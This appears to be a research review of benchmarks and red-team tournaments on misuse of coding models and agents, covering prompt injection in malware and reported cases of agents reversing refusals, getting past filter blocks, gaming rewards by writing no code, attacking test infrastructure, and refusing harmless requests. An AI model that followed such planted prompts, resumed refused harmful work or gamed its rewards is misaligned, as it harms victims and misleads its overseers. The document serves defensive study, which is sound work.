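About a quarter of the 1,377 requests (342) name a scam site, which makes it less surprising when the answer does too. Leaving out these requests barely changes the results, so the models were mostly supplying the addresses themselves. On the other 1,035 requests, the share of answers that name a scam site ranges from 13.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48.8% for DeepSeek.

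Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 came largely from its filter. Among completed programs, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. If the blocked requests were like the rest, about 430 of the 553 that Gemini's filter stopped would have led to a program with no malicious address. The filter may have picked out risky requests better than this estimate assumes, but it still blocked requests from people who had done nothing wrong.

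Among general-purpose safety filters, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged about 8%. When GPT-4o could search the web and was told to check each address, its rate of malicious programs fell from 50% to 29%. Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler defence: comparing every address in a program with existing scam databases before showing the program to the user. They knew of no developer that did this at the time.

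### Whether Scam2Prompt tests jailbreaking

*Scam2Prompt* doesn't test jailbreaking, because its requests are legitimate and declining them would be a false refusal. The model should write a working program with a safe address, or warn that it can't provide one. Chen and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their study, and the conference summary of *Scam2Prompt* makes the same point.

The user isn't the attacker either. If anyone has attacked the model, the scammers have, possibly before its training began. In the cryptocurrency case, they had spread documentation containing their addresses across GitHub and other sites that programmers trust. A model trained on those pages could learn to associate the address with the task. This resembles prompt injection, except that the planted text enters through the training data instead of a file the model opens while working.

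Poisoned training data plausibly explains most of the results, particularly as the models had no access to the web, but Chen and colleagues infer this from the output and didn't examine the training data. Some addresses may instead be guesses. A model that doesn't know the right address may invent a likely-looking one that a scammer has also chosen. The cause makes little difference to the victim, but it matters for prevention, because cleaning the training data wouldn't stop a model from guessing. Relying on any single detector also allows some false alarms.

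Scam2Prompt's requests have no harmful purpose, though Young and Moody include it in their review of malicious-code prompts as a set whose requests never state one. Averaging its results with those of MOCHA or *RMCBench* would be a mistake, because a high refusal rate is good on those tests and mostly bad on Scam2Prompt.

### What single-turn tests miss

MOCHA measures whether a model recognises a harmful purpose when the evidence builds up slowly, whereas tests made of single malicious requests present all the evidence at once. A model can do well on single-request tests and badly on MOCHA, as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did.

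CIRCLE and Scam2Prompt look for harm in the generated program rather than in the request. In CIRCLE, the danger is what the code does to the computer running it, whatever reason the user gives. In Scam2Prompt, the danger is a single address in otherwise useful code, which studying the user's intentions would never reveal. Better refusal training would help little with either problem, but resource limits and address checks could help a lot.

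Decomposition is the hardest of the three to defend against because it has no technical fix as simple as those for the other two. Better tests would also help most here. Researchers could pair each malicious conversation with an honest project that needs the same parts. They could also record at which message the model first refuses and how much of the program the user has by then, since a refusal at the fifth message is not useful resistance if the model has already supplied four-fifths of a working program.

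## Tests in which agents write and run the code

Most of the tests described so far end when the model replies, but a code agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so it can refuse at one step and comply at the next. The agent also has a workspace, which is a folder of files. The malicious purpose can be in those files, so that the user only has to ask the agent to finish a function. The agent leaves behind a program, which researchers can run in an isolated container to see what it does.

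An agent's resistance also depends on its framework, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out its commands and returns the results.

### Checking the computer as well as the reply

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 agents, each pairing a language model with one of three frameworks (OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeAct or ReAct). The models, such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama, are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

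RedCode tests agents on 4,050 execution cases, each a request for a risky operation, such as deleting the file that lists a Linux computer's user accounts. When the agent finishes, a script written for that case checks inside the container whether the file is still there. The script records a refusal, a failed attempt or a success, so a false report of deleting the file doesn't count as a success.

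Some of RedCode's 25 kinds of operation, such as generating random numbers predictably, are closer to ordinary bugs than to attacks. Agents refused these less often than operations that would damage the operating system or its files, so RedCode's overall refusal rate doesn't measure only resistance to misuse.

Agents refused the same operations less often when the request described them in words than when it gave the code. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent has to interpret a description before the danger becomes apparent. The code is also short, and the dangerous command is easy to see.

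Another 160 prompts ask for malware by giving a function's name and inputs, with a comment describing what it should do. Guo and colleagues ran these on nine models, first alone and then as agents that could test and revise their code. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Refused, alone | Refused, as agent | Judged correct, alone | Judged correct, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
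| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18.1% | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 11.3% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11.3% | 1.3% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 0.0% | 46.3% | 75.3% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that more capable models wrote more effective harmful software. This was true of the GPT-4 models when they worked alone. As agents, however, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral-7B overtook the GPT-4 models, partly because they refused almost nothing, and Claude Opus produced very little despite being capable. Guo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.448 between programming ability and success at writing malware, but with nine models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

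The improvement from model to agent is also hard to interpret, because the agents could see the judge's score and comments while revising. Some of the improvement may come from learning what the judge scored highly. Commercial antivirus products, which gave the agents no feedback, flagged at most 5.6% of any agent's programs.

A follow-up, *RedCodeAgent* (2025), manually checked programs that a language-model judge had counted as successes on these prompts. Most contained fairly complete malicious code, but the judge had also accepted fragments and outlines.

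### When the workspace carries the purpose

JAWS-Bench varies how much malicious code is in the workspace when the agent starts. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, built three versions:

- The empty workspace has no code, and the agent gets one of 182 requests from *RMCBench*, with or without telltale words.
- The single-file workspace contains a malicious program with a piece missing, which the agent has to fill in. There are 100 of these, also from *RMCBench*.
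- The multi-file workspace contains a small malicious project with the body of one function missing. An uncensored open-weight model wrote these projects from the 182 requests, and 180 passed automated and manual checks.

The team ran each of seven models once per task in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. The table shows the six models with results for all three workspaces. "Success" is the share of tasks in which the judge considered the agent's output harmful, and "ran" is the share in which the agent produced a harmful program that ran without errors.

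| Model | Empty: success | Empty: ran | Single file: success | Single file: ran | Multi-file: success | Multi-file: ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 19% | 88% | 7% | 91% | 44% |
| o1 | 23% | 10% | 53% | 4% | 61% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 42% | 84% | 3% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 34% | 94% | 8% | 87% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 74% | 41% | 55% | 4% | 73% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 23% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 20% |
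| Average | 54% | 28% | 71% | 4% | 74% | 31% |

The paper's own averages for the empty workspace, 58% and 27%, also include Llama-3-8B.

GPT-4.1 showed the most striking change, complying with 33% of the requests in an empty workspace and 97% of the multi-file tasks. The multi-file projects came from the same requests, so JAWS-Bench comes close to comparing the same malicious goals expressed in words and in code, which *RMCBench* did not do. This result supports the idea that models treat completing existing code as routine work.

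The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the agent has to write the whole program in an empty workspace but only a single function in a multi-file one. The judge also counted any completion of a malicious project as harmful, even if the added lines would be harmless in another project. This looser definition probably raises the success rates, but it can't explain the rise in compliance, which the judge assessed separately.

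Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B probably appear safer when the workspace contains code because they struggle to edit files. The judge treated a file with the gap still in it as a refusal, so an agent that tried and failed to edit the file could count as having refused. In about half of the single-file runs, at least one attempt to edit the file failed, and in about 11% the problem lasted until the end.

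The wording of requests affected results for agents, as it had for models on their own. In the empty workspace, the average success rate across all seven models was 45% for requests with telltale words and 71% for requests without them. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 15% to 49%. The paper gives both 26% and 65% as o1's rate for requests without telltale words, but only 26% fits o1's overall result.

Saha and colleagues also tested a simple defence on the multi-file tasks by instructing the agent to check both the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models they tested, and hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. The effect was larger than Zhou and colleagues got from a standing instruction on MOCHA, perhaps because this one directs the agent to the files. But Saha and colleagues didn't try it on harmless projects,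 so it is unknown how often it would cause false refusals.

### From agreeing to a program that runs

Saha and colleagues judged each attempt in four stages:

1. **Compliance:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, decides whether the agent refused.
2. **Attack success:** the same model decides whether the output is harmful.
3. **Syntax:** software checks that the code follows the rules of its programming language.
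4. **Execution:** a separate agent, which can read and run files but not edit them, tries to run the program in a container.

Only output that the judge considers harmful goes on to the last two stages, so a harmless program can't count as a working attack.

One program described in the paper failed at the fourth stage. The agent had complied, the judge had considered the result harmful, and the code had no syntax errors. But the judging agent found that the program would crash when run, because it used a pause function without importing the module that contains it. The usual definition would still count this as a successful jailbreak.

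The same thing happened on a larger scale in the single-file workspace. DeepSeek-R1 complied in 97 of 100 attempts and produced harmful output in 84, but the code was free of syntax errors in 24 and ran in three. A researcher could report this agent's attack success rate as 84% or 3%, depending on whether they count harmful output or code that runs.

Both figures differ somewhat from what an attacker would experience. The 3% is probably too low, because a missing module is easy to fix and the attacker could ask the agent to fix it. But a program passed if it finished without reporting an error, which doesn't show that it did its job. A worm that found no other computers to infect might pass, while a working keylogger might fail because it is designed to run until somebody stops it. RedCode's scripts are better because they check whether the harm occurred, but each script works only for an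 operation with a known result.

The judges seem reliable. Saha and colleagues compared the first two stages with human labels on 100 outputs and found three disagreements, all involving an "unclear" label. They also checked 50 verdicts on execution and agreed with all of them.

The gap between how often attempts produced harmful code and how often they produced working code varied by type of malware. For adware, 61% of attempts produced harmful code and 56% produced code that ran. For rootkits the figures were 64% and 27%, presumably because a rootkit has to work deep inside an operating system, where small mistakes stop it from working. Counting only harmful output would make the two look about equally easy to obtain.

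### Refusals that don't last

Saha and colleagues also gave the openly malicious requests to the same seven models without an agent framework. Putting a model in an agent multiplied its attack success rate by 1.6 on average:

| Model | Success, alone | Success, as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 15% |
| Mistral Large | 32% | 58% |
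| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 26% |
| o1 | 10% | 19% |

The 1.6 figure is the average of seven ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models that started with low success rates. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, or about 1.4-fold. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell, apparently because it often agreed to help but then asked for clarification, and nobody was there to answer.

In one logged run, GPT-4.1 refused to write a program for flooding a server with traffic, then reversed its refusal. OpenHands was running without a human user, so it automatically sent a message telling the model to carry on and not to ask a person for help. The model then planned to offer educational material, but ended up writing what it described as a simulation. Saha and colleagues say that later steps in such runs can expand partial snippets into complete programs.

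They conclude that planning and tool use weaken a model's initial decision to refuse. That may be right, but the agents also received a second request after refusing, and the models on their own did not. A fairer test would send the same follow-up message to the model without any tools, as a person chatting with it could. If the model reversed its refusals just as often, the cause would be the second request, and a framework could avoid much of the problem by ending the run when the model refuses.

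Longer runs don't always weaken refusals, though. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn refusal for eight models on AgentHarm, a general test of agent misuse. Refusal rates differed by about six percentage points on average, and four models refused more in the longer runs while four refused less. The two versions also used different prompts and tools, so this is only rough evidence.

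Resistance over a long run also varies greatly between models. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in office and software tasks averaging 14.7 turns, with a simulated user who adapted to each reply. The unsafe completion rate was 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 58% for Mistral Large 3. BLINDSPOT isn't specific to code, and these rates don't show how many of the unsafe runs began with a refusal.

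A run doesn't always end when an external filter blocks a response. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find security flaws, Anthropic's safeguards blocked at least one response in 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with Claude Opus 5. Both models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 11 of the 66 runs with a blocked response, the agent still triggered the flaw. A count of blocked responses would therefore overstate how many attempts the filter stopped.

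### Two tests of coding agents from 2026

*AgentHazard* tests a wide range of misuse. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, wrote 2,653 tasks in which the agent has to repair or complete something in a realistic workspace, and the only way to finish is to do harm, such as stealing data or installing a backdoor. Each step looks plausible by itself. They ran mostly open-weight models in three frameworks: Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow. The table gives the attack success rates for the six models they tried in all three:

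| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

The framework can matter more than the model. Kimi-K2 looks fairly resistant in Claude Code but has almost no resistance in IFlow. Feng and colleagues describe Claude Code as consistently safer than OpenClaw and IFlow, but three of the six models were less resistant in it than in OpenClaw. Only IFlow ranked the same for every model, with the highest attack success rate. None of these results are for Claude models, including those from Claude Code.

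In JAWS-Bench, the agent framework barely affected GPT-4.1's overall success rate, which was 32% in OpenHands and 31% in SWE-Agent, but it changed the rates for particular kinds of request. Openly malicious requests succeeded 15% of the time in OpenHands and 29% in SWE-Agent, while requests without telltale words succeeded 49% of the time in OpenHands and 33% in SWE-Agent.

Feng and colleagues also measured how harm built up as an agent worked through the steps. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in OpenClaw, the judge rated 30% of runs harmful after one step and 68% after three. The best of four safety classifiers that read only the instructions flagged 4% of tasks from the first step and 27% from all the steps.

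AgentHazard's main weakness is that it relies on a language model to read the record of each run and decide whether it was harmful. The paper also gives two overall rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in Claude Code, 57.8% and 43.0%, without explaining the difference. The large gaps between frameworks are probably real, but small differences in the table may not be.

*MOSAIC-Bench* has a narrower subject and much stronger scoring. Each of its 199 tasks is divided into three work tickets that together create a security hole in a web application. Steinberg and Gal gave the tickets to nine commercial coding agents, then attacked each finished application with a prepared program, so the scoring did not depend on a judge's opinion. They repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand, and all 100 were genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant agent and GPT-5.3 the least, but the agents refused only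 twice across all the runs.

When the researchers put the whole change into a single request, Claude agents mostly refused, while OpenAI's mostly wrote a secure version instead. Measuring safety by refusal rate alone would have made OpenAI's agents look much less safe than they were.

By default, each agent started every ticket with no memory of the earlier ones. The paper says that letting agents remember the whole conversation closed about half of the gap between divided and direct requests, but its figures for the four agents tested both ways show that it closed only 4% to 35%. Forgetting the earlier tickets therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Even with the full history, the agents often failed to notice what the tickets amounted to as a whole.

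Agents can also cause harm when nobody intends it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless requests and used fixed tests to check whether they completed the task and whether they caused a specific kind of damage. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. The benchmark doesn't measure jailbreaking, but it shows why misuse tests need harmless tasks for comparison, since some of the harm they record may result from carelessness.

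Reviewing the finished code seems a more promising defence against divided requests than judging each ticket. Steinberg and Gal had other models review the combined changes, and on average they approved about a quarter of those with a confirmed security hole. When five models were told to review the code as an attacker would, they missed between 3.0% and 17.6%. A small open-weight model caught 88.4% and wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real changes from GitHub. An attacker who knew about the reviewer could probably do better, because the researchers had selected the tickets without this kind of review in mind.

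## Red-team tournaments and training against attacks

Most of the tests described so far used the same prewritten attacks on every model. Real attackers can watch how a particular model responds and concentrate on whichever strategy works, so one serious weakness can matter more than good average resistance.

An adaptive attacker is therefore a harder test, but its results are difficult to compare across models because no two models face quite the same attacks. One solution, which Amazon used in 2025, is to set several attackers against several defenders and average the results.

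### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between ten university teams funded by Amazon. Five were red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They built programs that converse with a code model and try to make it misbehave. The other five teams built code models to resist them. There were three tournaments and a final. In each tournament, every red team's program had 200 conversations with every defending model, for a total of 5,000, and each conversation had up to five prompts.

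From the second tournament on, the programs first had 200 unscored conversations with each defender. They could adapt automatically based on these conversations, but the teams couldn't adjust them by hand before the scored round. Amazon also shuffled the teams' labels, so the teams didn't know which opponent they were facing.

All five defenders started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Amazon built it for the contest so that the red teams couldn't recognise a public model and study its parameters. Defenders could retrain it and add small filters, so differences between their results come from safety training and filters. This is rarely true when researchers compare commercial models.

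An attack could succeed in two ways. The first was to get the defender to write Python code with a security flaw that Amazon's code analyser rated medium or worse. If the analyser found no such flaw, three cybersecurity experts decided by majority whether the defender had helped with a malicious request. Only the second way is jailbreaking. The experts counted any code written in reply to a malicious request as a successful attack, even if the code was harmless.

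To stop red teams from repeating one good trick, Amazon multiplied each team's attack success rate by a score for how much its successful conversations differed in wording. Defenders had a different shortcut, which was to refuse everything, so Amazon cut their scores if their models became less useful:

*score = D × (U / 100)⁴*

Here *D* is the percentage of attacks that the defender withstood, and *U* is its usefulness as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. Because *U* is raised to the fourth power, a defender that keeps 84% of the original's usefulness loses half its score. In the first tournament, one team withstood 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of the usefulness. It scored 27.1 and came fourth, behind a team that withstood 50.3% of attacks and lost no usefulness.

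Amazon measured usefulness with harmless security questions, programming problems and everyday tasks such as reading a database. After the second tournament, it disguised some harmless problems with the red teams' simple jailbreaks, which penalised defenders that had only learned to recognise a jailbreak's format. Some conversations opened with a malicious request before moving to a harmless one, to detect models that kept refusing.

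### Results of the tournaments

Adding up the five defenders' results gives these totals for each tournament's 5,000 conversations:

| Outcome | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a malicious request | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Insecure code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Technical failure, counted against the defender | 6 | 22 | 121 |
| Attacks withstood | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |

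Sahai and colleagues conclude that the defenders became safer with each tournament. The overall rate supports this only weakly, but help with malicious requests fell by 70%. Part of that fall may have occurred because the red teams turned increasingly to insecure code as it became the easier target. The experts also didn't label conversations in which the analyser had already found a flaw, so they may have missed some malicious help.

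The red teams' rankings also mostly reflect insecure code. In the third tournament, the top team scored 55.9, more than twice as much as the next team, with 529 cases of insecure code and only 31 of malicious help. The fourth-placed team got malicious help 85 times and the last-placed team 45 times, so a contest in jailbreaking alone would have had a different winner.

RedTWIZ, from NOVA University in Lisbon, came last. Its score rose from 27.8 to 34.9 between the first two tournaments, after it added new strategies and a planner to choose between them, and then fell to 12.3. *RedTWIZ* (2025) attributes the drop partly to more resilient defenders. Sahai and colleagues saw large swings in the rankings overall, and believe that defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them. Defenders could learn more from a red team that had been more successful in the previous tournament.

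Red teams had more success with jailbreaks when they began with harmless requests and introduced the malicious purpose gradually. Gradual escalation had also worked well when students of Giarrusso and colleagues attacked a small chat model.

Four teams from each side reached the final, where eight experts also attacked the defenders' models by hand and judged the originality of the red teams' methods. According to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, the winners were PurpCorn-PLAN, a defending team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and PurCL, a red team from Purdue University. The contest's base model was small even for 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to commercial products. The winning defence is more widely useful because its makers also tried it on other models.

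### How PurpCode trains a model

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes PurpCorn-PLAN's method, which has the same two stages as OpenAI's safety training. The model first learns to reason from written rules and then practises through reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, a model receives a prompt along with general rules about what to allow and refuse, plus hints about the mistakes the prompt might provoke. If the prompt asks for code to load a settings file, for example, the hint might identify the safe loading function. The model analyses the user's intent, works through a checklist and writes an answer. Automated checks then look for security flaws, help with malicious requests, incorrect code and false refusals. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers that passed, replacing the full rules with a short safety reminder so that the model would learn to recall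 the rules. They considered the 8-billion-parameter challenge model too small to write good reasoning, so they used DeepSeek-R1 to write its training examples.

In the second stage, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and similar checks give each one a reward *r*. The training method compares each answer with the rest of its group:

*advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation*

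Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For instance, four answers with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 would have advantages of about 1.2, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.0.

Liu and colleagues at first gave the full reward to any answer to a secure-coding task that contained no insecure code, and the model learned that it could earn this reward by writing no code. They then gave 1 for secure code, 0.8 for an answer without code and 0 for insecure code. These rewards alone can't prevent false refusals, because a model that would write secure code less than 80% of the time still earns more on average by refusing. They therefore also trained the model on ordinary programming problems and basic security questions, for which a refusal earned nothing.

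### Gains on the challenge model

Liu and colleagues measured progress by running successive versions of the challenge model on about 1,000 recorded conversations from each tournament. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each version withstood:

| Version | Tournament 1 attacks | Tournament 2 attacks | Tournament 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 32.2 | 33.1 | 32.8 |
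| After learning the rules | 92.1 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 97.7 | 97.8 | 81.3 |

Learning the rules doubled the model's success against the third tournament's attacks, and reinforcement learning then multiplied it by 1.2. Simple text filters added one point. The model's score fell from 57.6% to 54.1% on one of Amazon's programming tests and stayed at about 93% on the other.

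These results also show how quickly a fixed set of attacks becomes easy to withstand. The three sets were equally hard for the untrained model. The finished model withstood nearly 98% of the attacks from the first two tournaments, which its developers could study while they improved it, but only 81% of the latest ones. Testing it with the first tournament's attacks alone would have overstated its resistance. Even 81% may be too high, because a recorded attack can't adapt to a new model's answers.

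### Gains on open models

The combined score for the challenge model doesn't separate jailbreaks from insecure code, but Liu and colleagues' tests on open-weight models do. These are their results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, alongside SafeCoder, an earlier training method for secure code:

| Test (%) | Original | After rules | After reinforcement learning | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
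| Secure code under the contest's attacks | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 | 67.9 |
| Safe responses to the contest's malicious requests | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Safe responses to CyberSecEval's attack requests | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 99.5 |
| Harmless CyberSecEval requests answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 26.3 |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 48.8 |
| Programming problems solved (MBPP+) | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 59.0 |

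PurpCode made this model much better at writing secure code but hardly changed how it handled malicious requests, which it already handled well. On 1,000 CyberSecEval requests it did slightly worse, with unsafe responses rising from about 9 to 38. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to randomness. The choice of prompts would not normally explain a rise that large, although another training run might have turned out differently.

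Harder jailbreaks are more informative. Liu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4. Under a multi-turn jailbreak that approaches the harmful goal step by step, the PurpCode model withstood 87.8% of attempts and Sonnet 4 withstood 70.7%. This lead is substantial, but the team had used the same jailbreak method to generate some of its safety prompts, so PurpCode may have been trained on similar attacks. Sonnet 4 did slightly better against two of the three kinds of template jailbreak.

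### Attack collections as training data

Most of MOCHA is training data. Zhou and colleagues used its 10,084 training examples to fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Refusal rates rose by up to 36% on MOCHA itself and by up to 32.4% on malicious coding prompts from other researchers. The increase on outside prompts is better evidence that the training works, since a model can improve on MOCHA by learning patterns specific to the model that wrote it. Zhou and colleagues also kept logic bombs out of the training data, so their logic-bomb test measures whether a model can refuse a kind of malware it wasn't trained on.

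They report that coding ability held up, as measured by the average score on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. These are sets of short, ordinary programming problems, so a stable score doesn't rule out more false refusals of security work.

The two Illinois projects share several researchers, and Liu and colleagues trained the challenge version of PurpCode on about 3,600 extra prompts built in much the same way as MOCHA's. They designed these prompts to imitate the attacks they expected from the red teams. They don't report results without the extra prompts, so it is unclear how much the prompts contributed.

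PurCL, the winning red team, developed ASTRA, whose prompts give malicious requests a professional pretext. Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes the team as combining AI security with program analysis. According to Sahai and colleagues, the team's system looked for borderline requests, where automated judges disagreed about whether the model should help, and for faulty reasoning in a model's explanations of its refusals. These explanations help honest users but can also show an attacker what to change.

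Borderline requests should make especially good training data for a method like PurpCode's. If a model refuses a prompt every time, all its answers earn the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing. It learns most from requests that it handles well only some of the time. ASTRA's notes on the harmful purpose of each prompt would also help, because they provide a target for the model's reasoning. But Amazon's leaderboards hide the teams' names, so readers can't tell from them how many of PurCL's successes were jailbreaks or how much its attacks improved any defender.

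No collection of attacks covers everything, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that constraining a model's output format can also weaken refusal.

### The cost in false refusals

A high refusal rate can hide a model's failure to answer harmless requests. SafeCoder produced the highest share of safe responses to CyberSecEval's attack requests in the table, but it answered only about a quarter of the harmless ones.

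The second release of CyberSecEval introduced a measure for this, the false refusal rate:

*false refusal rate = harmless requests refused / harmless requests sent*

Liu and colleagues tested models on 750 of CyberSecEval's harmless requests, all for code or scripts. They replaced the original text-matching detector with a language-model judge, which they considered more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 96.1% of the requests appropriately, PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model 92.7%, OpenAI's o4-mini 92.5% and Qwen3-32B 77.5%. The remainder is roughly each model's false refusal rate, though it also includes a few irrelevant or unsafe answers.

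PurpCode's balance came from both stages of training. After the first stage, in which it learned the rules, the 32-billion-parameter model refused far more of these harmless requests than the original had. Reinforcement learning corrected this. A developer who stopped after the first stage could have ended up with a model that resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests from customers.

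Even if a model rarely refuses legitimate requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes, because most people who ask about security are not criminals. Imagine 10,000 suspicious-looking requests, of which 100 are malicious. A model that refuses 95% of the malicious requests and 7% of the others will refuse 95 malicious requests and 693 legitimate ones. The true proportions are unknown and must vary widely between products, but the same problem arises whenever attackers are rare.

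Many of those honest users will be defenders. Someone investigating a break-in may need a model to explain a piece of malware, reproduce an attack on a test machine or write a script that searches for signs of it elsewhere. A refusal delays urgent work and may push the investigator towards an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. A patient attacker can also switch models, so false refusals probably burden defenders more than attackers.

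False refusals can also make a model less safe. When a filter in Liu and colleagues' system wrongly rejected secure code, the challenge model sometimes became confused and complied with an attack later in the conversation. The team therefore limited its output filter to 13 insecure code patterns that it could identify with high confidence.

### Malware that provokes refusals

In 2026, attackers began trying to cause false refusals. Security companies increasingly use language models to check suspicious files, and a model that refuses to read a file can't report what is in it.

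The Hades campaign, for example, spread malicious packages through PyPI, a public library of Python software. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier quotes an analysis of a file that began with a long comment containing fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The comment didn't affect the malware, because computers skip comments when they run a program, but a language model reading the file might refuse to continue or lose track of its task before it reached the malicious code.

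A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 tried a shorter version against a target in Ukraine. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group took a script that installs further malware and added a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. The security company ESET found the script and named the technique GuardBreaker. *GuardBreaker*, an article on ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, describes two related tricks. Another prompt in the Hades campaign told any model reading the file to report the package as clean. A different package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window. By October, Fetterman (2026) was calling such techniques "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*.

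It is less clear how well these prompts work. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the method as a success in its headline. Schneier quotes a more cautious analysis, which claims only that the method can disrupt weak scanners, which pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. WeLiveSecurity likewise calls GuardBreaker an attempt.

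These attacks are a form of prompt injection that exploits safety training, so they should work better on models that refuse more readily at the mention of weapons. A scanner can treat a refusal as a warning sign and pass the file to other checks, such as running it in isolation to see what it does. That would be better than making the model less cautious about weapons. ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, told Markovic that some of these other checks may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

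A code model's developer could test for this weakness by adding forbidden text to malware samples and checking whether the model still describes them correctly. Amazon tested usefulness in a similar way, with conversations that started out malicious and then became harmless, but an analyst needs a model that keeps reading a file that is malicious throughout.

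## What developers and government testers report about current models

Developers have replaced most of the models tested in the academic studies. Much of the evidence about the models in use in late 2026 comes from their developers, who publish a system card with each major release. A system card describes what the model can do, what risks it poses and how the company tested it.

Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Most of the figures below are for their immediate predecessors from September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Resistance can change between versions, so these figures are only a rough guide to the newest models.

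### What the models can do with safeguards off

The more capable a model is, the more a successful jailbreak matters. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The institute ran the models with safeguards off, so the results show what could happen if the safeguards failed but don't measure how hard the models are to jailbreak.

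Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 5 did so in 131. Mozilla had since fixed the flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Fable 5.1 has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1, but the 98% success rate doesn't show what the public could get from Fable, because Anthropic ran the test without Fable's filters.

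OpenAI likewise reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Concerned that the model had seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI ran Astra with the access it plans to give approved defenders. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced security tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real.

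Resistance to jailbreaks is also different from a model's tendency to break rules on its own. In one OpenAI test, a model given very hard hacking problems could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra's result is good news about accidents, but a model that never exceeds its instructions could still carry out a criminal's requests.

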